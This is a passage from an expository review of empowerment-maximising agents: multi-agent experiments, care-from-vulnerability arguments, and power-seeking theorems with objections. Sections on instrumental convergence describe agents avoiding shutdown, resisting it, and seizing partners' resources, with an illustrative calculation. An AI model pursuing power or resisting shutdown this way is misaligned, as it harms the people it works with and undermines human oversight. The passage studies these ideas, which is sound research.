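1. Each agent starts with any division of its power.
2. The first agent adds up the noise on each of its routes, including interference from everyone else's current division, and divides its power afresh against that noise.
3. Every other agent does the same, one after another.
4. The round repeats until no agent's division changes by more than a small tolerance.

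Each agent's division is then the best response to all the others. This calculation only measures what the agents could do, so none of them has moved yet. To choose a real action, each agent finds the one that would most raise its own empowerment at the next time step if the others did nothing. All the agents act, and the procedure starts again from the new state.

The rounds do not always settle. Wang (2025), in *Convergence of Iterative Water-Filling in Multi-User Non-Cooperative Power Control*, gives conditions under which they reach a single equilibrium from any starting point, essentially that interference is weak compared with each agent's own signal. Leshem and Zehavi (2009), in *Game theory and the frequency selective interference channel*, describe three radio transmitters that respond to each other simultaneously. All three move into the quieter of two frequency bands, which becomes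 crowded, so they all move to the noisier one, and they keep switching between the two forever. In another of their examples there is exactly one equilibrium, but the transmitters never reach it, whether they respond simultaneously or one at a time.

### Two agents at full power

Even when the agents do reach an equilibrium, it may be bad for all of them. Let two agents each have a power of 10 and sensor noise of 1, with $c = 1$, so that each feels the other's actions as strongly as its own. If both act at full power all the time, each has

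$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{10}{11}\right) = 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

If they take turns, the active agent meets no interference and the waiting agent sends no signal, so each averages

$$\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2}\log_2 11 = 0.86 \text{ bits}$$

Both agents would be better off taking turns. But more power raises an agent's score whatever the other agent is doing, so an agent that waits for its turn gets fewer bits than it could. The table shows each agent's average in bits per step, with agent A's first.

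| | B keeps to its turns | B always acts |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to its turns | 0.86, 0.86 | 0.23, 1.10 |
| A always acts | 1.10, 0.23 | 0.47, 0.47 |

Whichever column B chooses, A does better in the bottom row, and B likewise has a column that is better whichever row A chooses. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent treats the other's freedom as noise, but neither is hostile to the other. The dilemma depends on strong coupling. If less than about a third of each agent's power reached the other's sensor, both would do better by acting at the same time than by taking turns.

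The example limits an agent's power at each step. If the limit instead covers a whole sequence of actions, as in Shah and colleagues' model, an agent that waits half the time can use twice the power in its own turns, and taking turns is worth 1.10 bits. Leshem and Zehavi analyse this version for two radio links that share two frequency bands, with the bands in place of odd and even steps. With $c = 1$, taking turns is now also an equilibrium, because an agent gains nothing by moving power into the steps when the other agent acts.

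Perfect turn-taking is fragile, though. Suppose 90% of each agent's power reaches the other. By Leshem and Zehavi's formula, one agent's best reply to perfect turn-taking is to move 5% of its power into the other agent's steps. The other agent's best reply is then to move 9.5%, and so on, until both spread their power evenly and have 0.5 bits each.

Selfish agents can sometimes avoid this outcome without changing their aims. *Competitive Spectrum Management with Incomplete Information* (Noam, Leshem and Messer, 2010) studies two radio systems that each have only partial information about the other's situation. If both always spread their power over the whole band, they are in an equilibrium that can be poor for both. The paper also describes a near-equilibrium, which neither system could gain much by leaving. In it, the systems divide the band in some conditions and compete in others, and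 both transmit more than they would by always using the whole band.

### Linked pendulums

An agent whose sensor reads a single number can send its power along only one route, so it uses full power whatever the other agents do, as in the worked example. It can still improve its score by moving to a state where its own actions have more effect or the other agents' actions have less. In Shah and colleagues' first experiment, two physically linked agents do this.

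Two agents each control a pendulum by applying torque at its hinge, and an elastic tendon joins the pendulums' tips. Each agent senses only its own pendulum's angle and looks 1.3 seconds ahead. Like the pole on the cart, a pendulum is easiest to influence when it is upright, so each agent tends to swing its pendulum up and hold it there. Shah and colleagues varied how much torque each agent could apply and counted a pendulum as up if it ended within one radian, about 57 degrees, of the vertical.

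When one agent was much stronger, it usually got its own pendulum upright and kept it there, while the tendon held the weaker agent's pendulum down. When the two had similar strength, both pendulums could rise together. With less than about 0.5 units of torque, neither agent got its pendulum up.

Agents that rose together each had high empowerment, but generally less than a dominant agent had. Part of that difference may come from torque, because a dominant agent has more torque than its partner, and more torque means more empowerment even without a tendon. The comparison therefore only tentatively suggests that equal agents cooperate because neither is strong enough to do better by dominating. Still, the same objective produces domination or cooperation depending on the agents' relative strength, even though neither agent's objective includes the other's options.

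### A flock that splits in two

In the second experiment, 125 agents moved on a flat surface where an agent leaving on one side came back on the other. They followed the Vicsek model, a standard simulation of flocking in which each agent moves at a constant speed and turns towards the headings of its neighbours. Shah and colleagues gave each agent some control over how it turned, and a sensor that read only its own heading.

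When the agents weren't maximising empowerment, the flock soon lined up. Physicists measure alignment with an order parameter, the length of the agents' average heading vector, which is 1 when all the agents head the same way and 0 when their headings cancel out. It rose to nearly 1. Average empowerment fell steadily, because an agent in an aligned flock has little control over its heading when its neighbours pull it back whenever it turns.

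When each agent maximised its own empowerment, the order parameter stayed near 0 and average empowerment stayed much higher. Starting from random headings, the agents still gathered into thin filaments and then into a single band that wrapped around the surface, with two streams moving in opposite directions.

The split may preserve control because an agent near the other stream has neighbours heading both ways, and their pulls partly cancel. Shah and colleagues suspect that headings agree closely within each stream, so agents far from the boundary may gain less from the split. Agents in this flock affect each other only at close range, and pairs less than 1.76 units apart had roughly 700 times as much influence on each other as pairs at up to twice that distance. The two streams therefore formed through interactions between near neighbours, and no agent aimed to divide the whole flock.

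### Earlier work on shared information and coordination

The idea that empowerment might draw agents together is much older than these experiments. In 2007, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv studied when two agents gain control by being near each other (*Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour*). They put two agents of various shapes on a small grid where neither could move into the other. Each agent sensed its own position and between 0 and 6 bits of information about the other's, with some noise.

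Empowerment rose only if the agents could both collide and sense each other, and it rose more when they sensed more. Making the agents bulkier, so that they collided more often, also raised empowerment at first, but very bulky agents could hardly move and their empowerment fell again. The gains were tiny, with every value below 0.02 bits. Some of the gain was probably the power to obstruct each other, because control over another agent's position counts as empowerment if the sensor includes that position. This is less friendly than the word "collaboration", which Capdepuy and colleagues use, might suggest.

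With more agents on a larger grid, empowerment was highest at an intermediate density, because agents had little to influence when the grid was sparse and could hardly move when it was crowded. Capdepuy and colleagues then put 1,000 agents on a grid of 100 by 100 cells. Each agent counted the others in the seven-by-seven square around it and moved towards whichever count had given the most empowerment so far. Dense clusters formed, some surrounded by a membrane-like ring of agents, and other runs produced pulsing groups or regions of different density. Every structure eventually dissolved, because the statistics agents gathered in their new surroundings changed their estimates of empowerment and therefore their behaviour.

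Five years later, in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv asked how much agents could gain by coordinating their actions. They used a multiple-access channel, in which two transmitters send to one receiver. Both agents' actions feed into a single state of the world, which both agents see in full. Each agent's actions are therefore part of a joint message, whereas in Shah and colleagues' model another agent's actions are noise because each agent has its own sensor.

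Two agents can sometimes write more information into the world by coordinating through a shared signal than by acting independently, but a small change in their available actions can remove this advantage. On a line of cells where each agent can step left, step right or stay put, agents that start two cells apart cannot collide, and their joint total is 3.17 bits with or without coordination. If they start side by side, coordination raises the total from 2.5 to 2.58 bits. If neither can stay put, the total is 2 bits with or without coordination, even for agents that collide.

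The gains from coordination can be larger in other cases, though in a numerical search through small channels it at most doubled the total. In one of the examples, two agents each choose an action, which becomes the outcome if they agree, and a coin toss decides if they differ. Each agent has the most control while the other's choice stays fixed, so both benefit from a shared signal for whose turn it is.

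Capdepuy and colleagues expected empowerment-driven agents to coordinate spontaneously for this reason, but their results don't establish that. The joint total treats two agents as one, so it doesn't show whether each has a reason to do its part. In the voting example, an agent that acts during the other's turn gains some control for itself and spoils the other's, as in the two-agent dilemma. Selfish agents can use a shared signal to work out how to take turns, but the signal doesn't give them a reason to wait.

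### Sharing a scarce resource

Agents can also interfere with each other without meeting, by using up something they all need. *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control* (Guckelsberger and Polani, 2014) simulated three agents that fed from one store of up to 12 units. Each round, an agent could eat 2 units or wait, and it died if it went two rounds in a row without food. It sensed only its own condition and the level of the store.

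To predict how much food the store would hold, an agent had to guess how much its peers would eat. Guckelsberger and Polani had some agents start out believing that their peers were greedy and ate at every opportunity, and others believing that their peers were frugal and ate about half the time. The agents revised these beliefs slowly as they saw what happened. Scarcity ran from 0, when the store could feed three greedy agents throughout, to 1, when there was no food.

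With no scarcity, agents that believed their peers were greedy and looked at least two rounds ahead ate all the time. At a scarcity of 0.25, agents that believed their peers were frugal ate while the store was full and began to save when it ran low. Those with longer horizons began saving earlier. Saving left food for the others, but the agents did it only because a fuller store gave each of them more possible futures. Each would have saved just as carefully if a leak had drained the store instead of the other two agents.

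At a scarcity of 0.75, not everyone could survive all eight rounds, and agents' beliefs about their peers mattered more. An agent that looked six rounds ahead and believed its peers were greedy had zero empowerment in every state, because it expected to starve whatever it did. Eating and not eating then scored the same, so it sometimes let itself die with food still in the store. An agent with the same horizon that believed its peers were frugal had up to 0.64 bits of empowerment and a reason to save food.

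Across 21,600 simulations, the two beliefs made little difference to how many agents were alive after eight rounds. But after four rounds of severe scarcity, many more agents were alive if they had initially believed their peers were frugal. At a scarcity of 0.75, all three agents with this belief were still alive after four rounds, even when they looked only one round ahead. Guckelsberger and Polani conclude that agents do best when they expect others to do what is best for the whole group. This is encouraging, but the agents got that belief from the experimenters, not from maximising empowerment.

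### Why some groups stay together

None of the agents in these experiments sought company for its own sake. In two other models, agents stay together because doing so gives them more possible futures.

Mann and Garnett begin with a group that must choose between two doors. One leads to four further options and the other to just one, and nobody knows which is which. The group's path entropy is highest when every agent is equally likely to take each of the five paths. Each agent then has a four-in-five chance of choosing the door with more options, whichever that is, so the agents' choices tend to match. For eight agents, the model gives a 17% chance that all pick the same door, compared with 0.8% if each tossed a coin.

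An agent that cannot tell which door is better can approximate this by following the others. If $A$ agents have already gone through the first door and $B$ through the second, and both futures are equally uncertain, it should take the first with probability

$$\frac{A+1}{A+B+2}$$

If three agents have gone through the first door and none through the second, the next agent has a four in five chance of choosing the first. Agents are even more likely to follow the others if one of the doors might be a dead end. Followers can benefit. Suppose each of eight agents has a 10% chance of noticing a danger behind one door, and the group always stays together. Each agent then has a 78% chance of avoiding the danger, compared with 55% alone.

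Mann and Garnett's model differs from the others by assigning the entropy to the group, as a measure of uncertainty about its future, which limits what the model can show about helping. They see no clear reason for an individual to want more of this entropy. The agents also never get in each other's way, since any number can take the same path. Mann and Garnett list groups with conflicting preferences as a limitation, and the two-agent dilemma arises when there is conflict.

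Charlesworth and Turner (2019), in *Intrinsically motivated collective motion*, gave each agent its own objective. Their agents are discs on an endless plane, each with a circular eye of 40 sensors. A sensor is on if other discs block more than half of its view. At each step, an agent can go straight on at one of three speeds or turn 15 degrees left or right. It simulates every sequence of four moves, assuming all the other agents carry straight on, and counts the reachable states, meaning the different views it would have along the way. It then takes the first move that leads to the most views.

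Groups of 50 agents formed tight, moving flocks with an order parameter of about 0.98, close to that of real starlings. Collisions were a hundred to a thousand times rarer than in a comparison without the objective. The rule contains no instruction to stay close or fly in the same direction. It accounts for collisions only in that an agent stops counting views at the point where it would hit another agent.

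Charlesworth and Turner explain that agents seeking variety end up in an orderly formation because the objective rewards variety in the future and ignores how varied the flock is now. Neighbours that fly close together in the same direction can quickly change their relative positions, which gives each of them many possible views. Agents with horizons shorter than four steps drifted away from the flock more often. Flocks also broke up if the agents started too far apart or pointed in too many directions, because none of them could then see far enough ahead to find the orderly formation.

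### Why similar objectives give opposite results

Agents that keep their own options open align in Charlesworth and Turner's model but split into opposing streams in Shah and colleagues' model. Shah and colleagues note this contrast and emphasise the choice of sensor.

An agent that senses what it can see gets its options from its neighbours. In Charlesworth and Turner's model, a single disc more than about 25 radii away is too small to switch on any of the agent's sensors. Two discs that pass in opposite directions at normal speed move apart by 20 radii per step, so they lose sight of each other within two steps. An agent in an opposing stream would soon have little to look at. An agent that senses only its own heading gains no options from neighbours, which can only make its heading harder to control.

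The sensor matters just as much in the lattice of spins described earlier. A site in that lattice has no control when its neighbours are evenly split, but an agent that senses its own heading benefits most from an even split, because its neighbours' pulls cancel.

The coupling between agents also differs. The Vicsek rule turns an agent back towards its neighbours' heading, so an agent has less control over its movement when it joins a group. Charlesworth and Turner's discs can pass through each other and exert no forces, so they lose no control by flying in line. The shape of the space may add to the difference, since opposing streams keep meeting on a wrapped surface but separate permanently on an endless plane.

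Relative strength matters most in the pendulums. The agents within each of these flocks have the same abilities, so none can hold the others in place as a strong pendulum can hold a weak one. But even among equally able agents, the sensor and the coupling may not fully determine behaviour. In *Environmental path-entropy and collective motion* (2023), a follow-up to Charlesworth and Turner's work, agents maximise the entropy of their future views instead of the number of them, and they adopt several styles of group movement.

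### Cooperation as a by-product and help as an aim

A group can look cooperative even when its members have no interest in each other. *Entropically Driven Agents* mentions that hard spheres form crystals and long hard particles line up, although they have no objective. Flocks, streams and clusters are therefore poor evidence that option-maximising agents care about each other. A more informative test is to make one agent stronger and see what happens to its neighbour.

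Shah and colleagues ran the pendulum experiment again with a different objective for one agent. The left agent still maximised its own empowerment (an egoistic policy), while the right agent now maximised only the left agent's empowerment (an altruistic policy). The left pendulum got upright across a much wider range of strengths, including some at which it had been too weak to rise when both agents were egoistic.

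Two egoistic agents cooperated only while their strengths were similar. With enough extra torque, an egoistic right agent could hold the left pendulum down. An altruistic right agent could instead use extra torque to lift a weaker partner, and it became more useful as it grew stronger.

Shah and colleagues specified whose empowerment the altruistic agent should maximise, so the agent did not work out for itself whom to help, or that it should help anyone. In a flock of 100, they made one agent an egoistic leader and had the other 99 maximise the leader's empowerment. The leader's empowerment rose, and the leader flew against the flock while the others all lined up with each other.

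This formation probably helps the leader for the same reason that being upright helps a pendulum. An agent flying in exactly the opposite direction to its neighbours is at a tipping point, where the pulls from left and right balance and a small turn either way grows into a large one. The more closely the neighbours' directions agree, the sharper the tipping point. The 99 followers gave up most of the control over their own direction to give the leader this freedom, but this did not lower their score because their objective counted only the leader's options.

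## Whether long-term self-interest favours helping or disempowering others

An agent that counts only its own options has no instruction to help anyone. It might still help if it looks far enough ahead, because a partner it rescues today could be useful to it for years. But it might do better by taking the partner's resources instead. Researchers have argued for both outcomes from much the same starting point, an agent that tries to keep its options open for as long as possible. They disagree about whether other agents are more useful to it when they are free.

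### Care from vulnerability

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, make the hopeful argument. They have in mind machines that look after elderly people, respond to disasters or fly on space missions, and they hope that such machines can have reasons of their own to look after people. Polani, one of the inventors of empowerment, is among the co-authors. The argument has five steps:

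1. A physical agent is part of the world it acts on, so the world can damage its sensors, its limbs and whatever chooses its actions.
2. Unless the agent keeps working to prevent it, it drifts towards a breakdown from which it cannot recover. After that its empowerment is zero.
3. To last in a world that it cannot fully predict, the agent should keep many futures open and under its control, so it should maximise empowerment over a long horizon.
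4. Other agents can widen or narrow those futures. Agents that pool their resources and information can usually reach more futures than agents that work alone or fight.
5. An agent that depends on others in this way therefore gains by protecting and restoring their ability to act.

They add that the line between an agent and its surroundings may be flexible. An agent that treats whatever it can reliably predict and coordinate with as part of itself may come to include a dependable partner.

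The zero in step 2 follows from the definition of empowerment, and Christov-Moore and colleagues argue for steps 1 and 3 at some length. Steps 4 and 5, which matter most for other agents, rest on the assumption that the agents need each other enough. According to the paper, agents may restrict each other for short-term gain when one agent's options come at another's expense, but this often backfires over time. The paper outlines a framework for simulations but contains no simulations, and it leaves for future work whether maximising empowerment over several timescales leads to care for others.

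The paper's evidence comes from other people's experiments, including the pet-and-fence experiment and a 2024 study by Yoshida and Man. In that study, two agents each had to keep their internal condition in balance to survive. According to Christov-Moore and colleagues, agents that could only observe their partner's condition did not help. They helped only when the partner's condition formed part of their own drive. This is good evidence that designers can build agents that care, but it counts against the idea that care grows out of self-interest, because the experimenters had to extend the drive themselves.

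The paper's point about irreversible actions is stronger. An agent that doesn't know which futures it will need has reason to avoid steps it cannot undo, such as killing a potential partner. But this is a better reason to keep others alive than to keep them free, since an agent can lock a partner up and release it later. Christov-Moore and colleagues write that an agent may depend on others "maintaining integrity and controllability", and a farmer who keeps a horse healthy also keeps it behind a fence. Among people, too, dependence can go together with exploitation. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* (Albarracin, de Jager and colleagues, 2025) argues that powerful people and groups gain much of their power by relying on others, sometimes by exploiting them, and that this power then tends to grow.

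A further difficulty with relying on vulnerability, which Christov-Moore and colleagues point out, is that greater empowerment can make an agent less vulnerable. If an agent looks after others because it is vulnerable, it has less reason to help them as it succeeds in empowering itself. They also accept that an agent built to preserve itself might resist shutdown, though they suspect that powerful agents with no stake in the world would be more dangerous.

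### Instrumental convergence and POWER

The pessimistic argument starts from instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means. Someone who wants to paint and someone who wants to build a hospital can both use money, and both need to stay alive. The same idea also gives a helper a reason to offer more options to someone whose goals it does not know. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual statement of the idea for artificial agents in 2012, and researchers have since tried to prove versions of it.

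Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measured the general usefulness of a state. Let a reward function $R$ give each state a reward, and let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the largest discounted total that an agent can collect starting from state $s$. POWER averages this over many reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

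Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer affect. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down for good can only stay where it is, so its POWER is 0.5, the average value of one such number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a POWER of 0.67, the average value of the larger of two such numbers. If it can move freely among $k$ states, its POWER is $k/(k+1)$. Going from 10 states to 20 therefore raises POWER only from 0.91 to 0.95, whereas empowerment rises by one bit with every doubling. An agent that already has many options thus has much less to gain from taking more if its designer measures options by POWER rather than by empowerment.

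Turner and colleagues illustrate their main result with a small world in which an agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. It cannot return once it has chosen. Each room has two further states. The agent can stay in only one of them on the left, but in either of them on the right. The right-hand room therefore contains a copy of everything the agent can do on the left, and also lets it stay in a second state.

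If a reward function makes the left-hand room the better choice, swapping the rewards of the matching states in the two rooms makes the right-hand room better, because the agent can now collect on the right whatever made the left attractive. This swap pairs every reward function that favours left with one that favours right. So of all the ways to arrange a given set of rewards among the states, at least as many favour right as favour left.

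The general theorem holds for every discount factor, but only under two conditions. The futures that follow one action must contain a copy of those that follow the other, once some pairs of states have swapped labels. The agent must also have no other way into the states concerned. Turner and colleagues admit that few environments have such exact symmetries. The conditions are easier to meet for an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, because only the places where it can end up matter. Such an agent tends to avoid ending up in a single state it cannot leave, and shutdown is usually represented as such a state.

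"At least as many" allows for a tie, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Tadepalli, shows that at least three quarters of the rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown in the same small world. The share could be far higher in a richer world such as Pac-Man, where the paper suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

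Even so, the best policy does not always seek the most POWER. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, one route leads to a state with a POWER of 0.75 and the other to a state with 0.67. With random rewards, the route to the lower-POWER state is better two times out of three, because the other route is a detour for most goals.

An option-maximising agent tries to keep its options open because that is its objective, so no theorem is needed to show that it will. The question for other agents is whether it gains by taking theirs. Benson-Tilsen and Soares modelled resources directly in 2016 and found that an agent with no interest in some part of the world usually still does better by stripping that part of resources and using them elsewhere. Turner and colleagues' theorem does not include the interests of any other agent. They conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate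 resources at others' expense, but write that they do not yet formally understand when or why seeking POWER disempowers others.

### Objections to the power-seeking theorems

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the theorems fall well short of showing that AI systems will disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but that does not mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. This is a fair reply to anyone who infers what an agent will do from what would be useful to it. It is less reassuring about an agent whose only objective is to have more options, because that agent has no other values to restrain it.

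He also questions what follows from counting rearranged reward functions. Most ways of shuffling his own values would have him robbing old ladies instead of helping them across the street, but his upbringing did not give him values at random. Training does not give an AI system random values either, so the share of rearrangements that favour power is a poor estimate of the share of trained systems that will seek it. Turner has since criticised his own earlier approach on related grounds, in a warning attached to Stavrianos's work on POWER. He now considers it a misconception to treat a reward function as a system's goal. Both criticisms matter more for systems whose goals are unknown than for an agent that does maximise its options.

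Thorstad's "Dreamland" objection does apply to option-maximising agents. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent might, say, count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most rearrangements of rewards favour going there. Thorstad concludes that either designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sophisticated agent would notice that the states are all much alike, in which case we also learn little about shutdown by counting states. An agent that maximised the number of reachable states would enter Dreamland. It would then stop competing for resources, but it would also abandon any partner that relied on it.

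Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might close off options by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with. This is close to the hopeful argument, and has the same weakness if the agent can control people and still interact with them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but thinks the claim may predict little because it is not always possible to rank an agent's options.

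### When agents compete for options

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, expects an agent to increase its own future options and reduce those of its competitors. He draws on an Othello program he wrote in 1980, which scored each position as a weighted sum of board features and learned the weights from experience. The program improved greatly when he added a feature for the number of moves open to it minus the number open to its opponent. After that, nobody in his department could beat it, and its opponents often had only one or two legal moves.

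Othello suits this strategy because one player's win is always the other's loss. Hibbard applies the lesson to competing agents generally, and imagines a future AI service that limits its users' choices by not mentioning some of them. He also accepts that an agent may sometimes do best by cooperating. The Othello program is therefore good evidence about what happens under pure competition, but not about how often agents will compete.

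Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a project that Turner supervised, analyses pure competition mathematically. Each player $i$ has a randomly chosen goal $t_i$ and picks an action $a_i$, while everyone else follows fixed strategies $\sigma_{-i}$. The player's POWER is the reward $r_i$ that it could expect from its best reply, averaged over its possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}_i = \mathbb{E}_{t_i}\left[\max_{a_i}\mathbb{E}\left[r_i \mid t_i, a_i, \sigma_{-i}\right]\right]$$

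In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards add up to the same number however they play. Stavrianos proves that their POWER adds up to at least that number, and that the two are equal only at a Nash equilibrium. In chess, scored as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, two beginners may both play so badly that perfect play would beat either of them. Each then has a POWER of 1, for a total of 2, even though their actual rewards add up to 0. Once they improve enough that neither can exploit the other's mistakes, the total falls to 0.

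Stavrianos takes this to suggest a wider principle, that when one agent gains POWER, another tends to lose it. The theorem, however, assumes a constant-sum game. A follow-up, *Game-theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, places constant-sum games at one extreme and games in which all players get the same reward at the opposite extreme. It gives a partial result that POWER is not scarce in games of the second kind. Most real relationships lie between the two extremes.

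Edouard Harris and Simon Suo explored part of this range in a series of experiments that ends with *Instrumental convergence* (2022). They put a simulated human and a simulated AI on a three-by-three grid. Each could move or stay put, and they could pass through each other, so there were 81 joint positions. For each of many random reward functions, the human learned the best policy while the AI moved at random. Harris and Suo then fixed the human's policy and let the AI learn the best response to it, to represent an AI that learns much faster than people do. They then calculated each one's POWER in every joint position.

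When the human and the AI always had the same reward function, they had the same POWER in every position. The human had slightly more POWER when the AI was in the centre and the human was in a corner (0.921) than the other way round (0.914), because the AI would use its freedom for their shared goal. When their reward functions were unrelated, the correlation between their POWER was about −0.5, and the human had the most POWER when it was in the centre and the AI was in a corner. Their POWER became positively correlated only once the correlation between their rewards exceeded about 0.2.

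Harris concludes that agents with unrelated goals tend to compete by default, but the experiment's set-up builds in some of the conflict. Rewards depend on both agents' positions together, so each agent has random preferences about where the other stands. If each cared only about its own cell, neither could affect the other's rewards on this board, and the correlation would be exactly zero. The human also never learns to respond to the AI. The result therefore applies best to a serious but narrower case, where people care about what an AI does to a shared world and cannot adapt in time.

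These experiments also cast doubt on the idea that a longer horizon leads to cooperation. In a maze, a short-sighted agent has about the same POWER at every junction, while a far-sighted agent's POWER is concentrated in a few central cells. Harris suggests that several far-sighted agents might compete for those cells, though he tested this concentration with only one agent. In a later experiment with two agents, a far-sighted AI gained POWER from being able to trap the human in a dead-end corridor. However, the AI had to stand at the corridor's mouth to do this, which limited its own options, and in this experiment it had more POWER when it kept those options.

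### An example of helping and seizing

A small calculation shows how these arguments can lead to opposite answers. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from any experiment. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can help a partner at a cost of 1 bit of its own options now. At each later step, the partner then returns 0.2 bits with probability $p$. The discount weights for all the later steps add up to $0.9 + 0.81 + \cdots = 9$, so helping is worth

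$$9 \times 0.2p - 1 = 1.8p - 1$$

Helping benefits the agent when its partner's reliability, $p$, is above 0.56. The net benefit is 0.62 bits with a partner that is 90% reliable and 0.8 bits with one that is perfectly reliable.

Now suppose the agent could instead seize the partner's resources. It would again lose 1 bit at first, but would then gain a guaranteed 0.3 bits at each of the nine later steps, for a net gain of $9 \times 0.3 - 1 = 1.7$ bits. This is more than twice what it could gain by helping even the most reliable partner. The agent would therefore seize the resources, even though helping can be better for it than doing nothing, as the hopeful argument claims.

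Small changes to the situation can reverse this. The table assumes a partner that is 90% reliable and gives all values in bits.

| Situation | Helping | Seizing |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.62 | 1.70 |
| Equal strength: seizing works only half the time | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Retaliation: a 40% chance that the agent gains nothing and loses 1 more bit | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Irreplaceable skills: a free partner returns 0.4 bits a step | 2.24 | 1.70 |
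| Longer horizon: discount factor of 0.99 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| Seized resources yield 5% less each step, discount factor of 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Seized resources yield 5% less each step, discount factor of 0.99 | 16.8 | 4.0 |

A longer horizon favours helping when seized resources would run down but a partner left free would keep producing, as when the partner is a skilled farmer and the resource is a store of grain. If each choice instead yields benefits at a constant rate, looking further ahead only increases the advantage of whichever choice was already better. If the resource is land that the agent could farm equally well, a far-sighted agent has even more reason to take it.

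The hopeful argument therefore depends not only on vulnerability and a long horizon, but also on partners that can resist, or that can do something the agent can neither do itself nor force them to do. These conditions can change as the agent becomes more capable, just as the linked pendulums rose together only while their strengths were similar. An agent that learns its partner's skills gains options and needs the partner less. In the example, helping is better than seizing only while an attempt to seize would succeed less than about 60% of the time. An agent strong enough to exceed that rate would do better to seize, however reliable its partner had been.

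## Rewarding an agent for another's options

An agent that pursues only its own options may have less reason to help others as it grows stronger. A designer can avoid this problem by rewarding the agent for someone else's options, as Shah and colleagues did with their altruistic pendulum. The agent then needs no selfish reason to increase its partner's options, and it does not have to know how the partner will use them.

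The usual alternative is goal inference, in which an assistant infers a person's goal from their actions and helps them reach it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the risk of inferring the wrong goal with a robot that operates four doors. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot guesses B and opens only that one. A robot that tried to increase the person's options would open both B and C. It would have no reason to open A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

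The case for this approach rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that having more options should help a person achieve almost any goal. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, cite Turner and colleagues' power-seeking theorem to support this. They accept that the theorem doesn't guarantee that more options will help any particular agent. Real people rarely meet the theorem's conditions, so for them it is at most a reason to expect that more options will help on average.

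### Assistance via Empowerment

Du and colleagues call their method Assistance via Empowerment, or AvE. The assistant's reward is

$$R(s_a,s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a,s_h) + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathfrak{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

where $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the person. The first term covers general requirements, such as avoiding collisions, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ sets the weight of the person's empowerment. If heavy objects block a hallway, such an assistant has a reason to clear a path, and the person then walks wherever they like. An assistant that carried them down the hallway would leave them passive.

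In the first test, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person on a grid. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal. It estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 possible sequences of moves, counting the different final positions of the person and the blocks, and taking the logarithm of that count. For comparison, another assistant kept a list of candidate goals and updated their probabilities each time the person moved. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals, and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal within 1,000 steps. The table shows the results for a person in the centre of the grid with a block on each side. The average number of steps excludes failed trials.

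| Assistant | Success | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.9 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from every cell on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited next to the block, and because they had stopped moving, the assistant learned nothing more and left the block there. The empowerment assistant avoided this failure, but the person took nearly twice as long to reach the goal with it as with the best goal-inference assistant.

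Computing empowerment is too slow for an assistant that learns while someone is using it. Du and colleagues therefore replaced it with a fast proxy. The program plays out several random continuations from the current state and measures the variance of the states where they end. This measures how far apart the outcomes are instead of how many a person can choose between. For example, two end points 20 metres apart have a variance of 100 and offer 1 bit of choice, whereas twenty-one end points spaced a metre apart over the same stretch have a variance of 37 and offer 4.4 bits. On the grid, the proxy still worked in 99% to 100% of trials, though the person needed more steps.

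The second test used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to bring a spacecraft down between two flags. A copilot program could override the player. Its inputs included the spacecraft's motion and the player's last 20 actions, but not the location of the flags. Du and colleagues trained one copilot with a reward for landing between the flags, and another with the same reward plus a small bonus for the empowerment proxy. Twenty people played 50 rounds with each copilot without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully in 17% of rounds with the first copilot and 33% with the second.

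Players agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale). They also reported more control over the spacecraft, but that difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions. Their comments suggest that this copilot kept the spacecraft steadier and gave them less control over the side thrusters.

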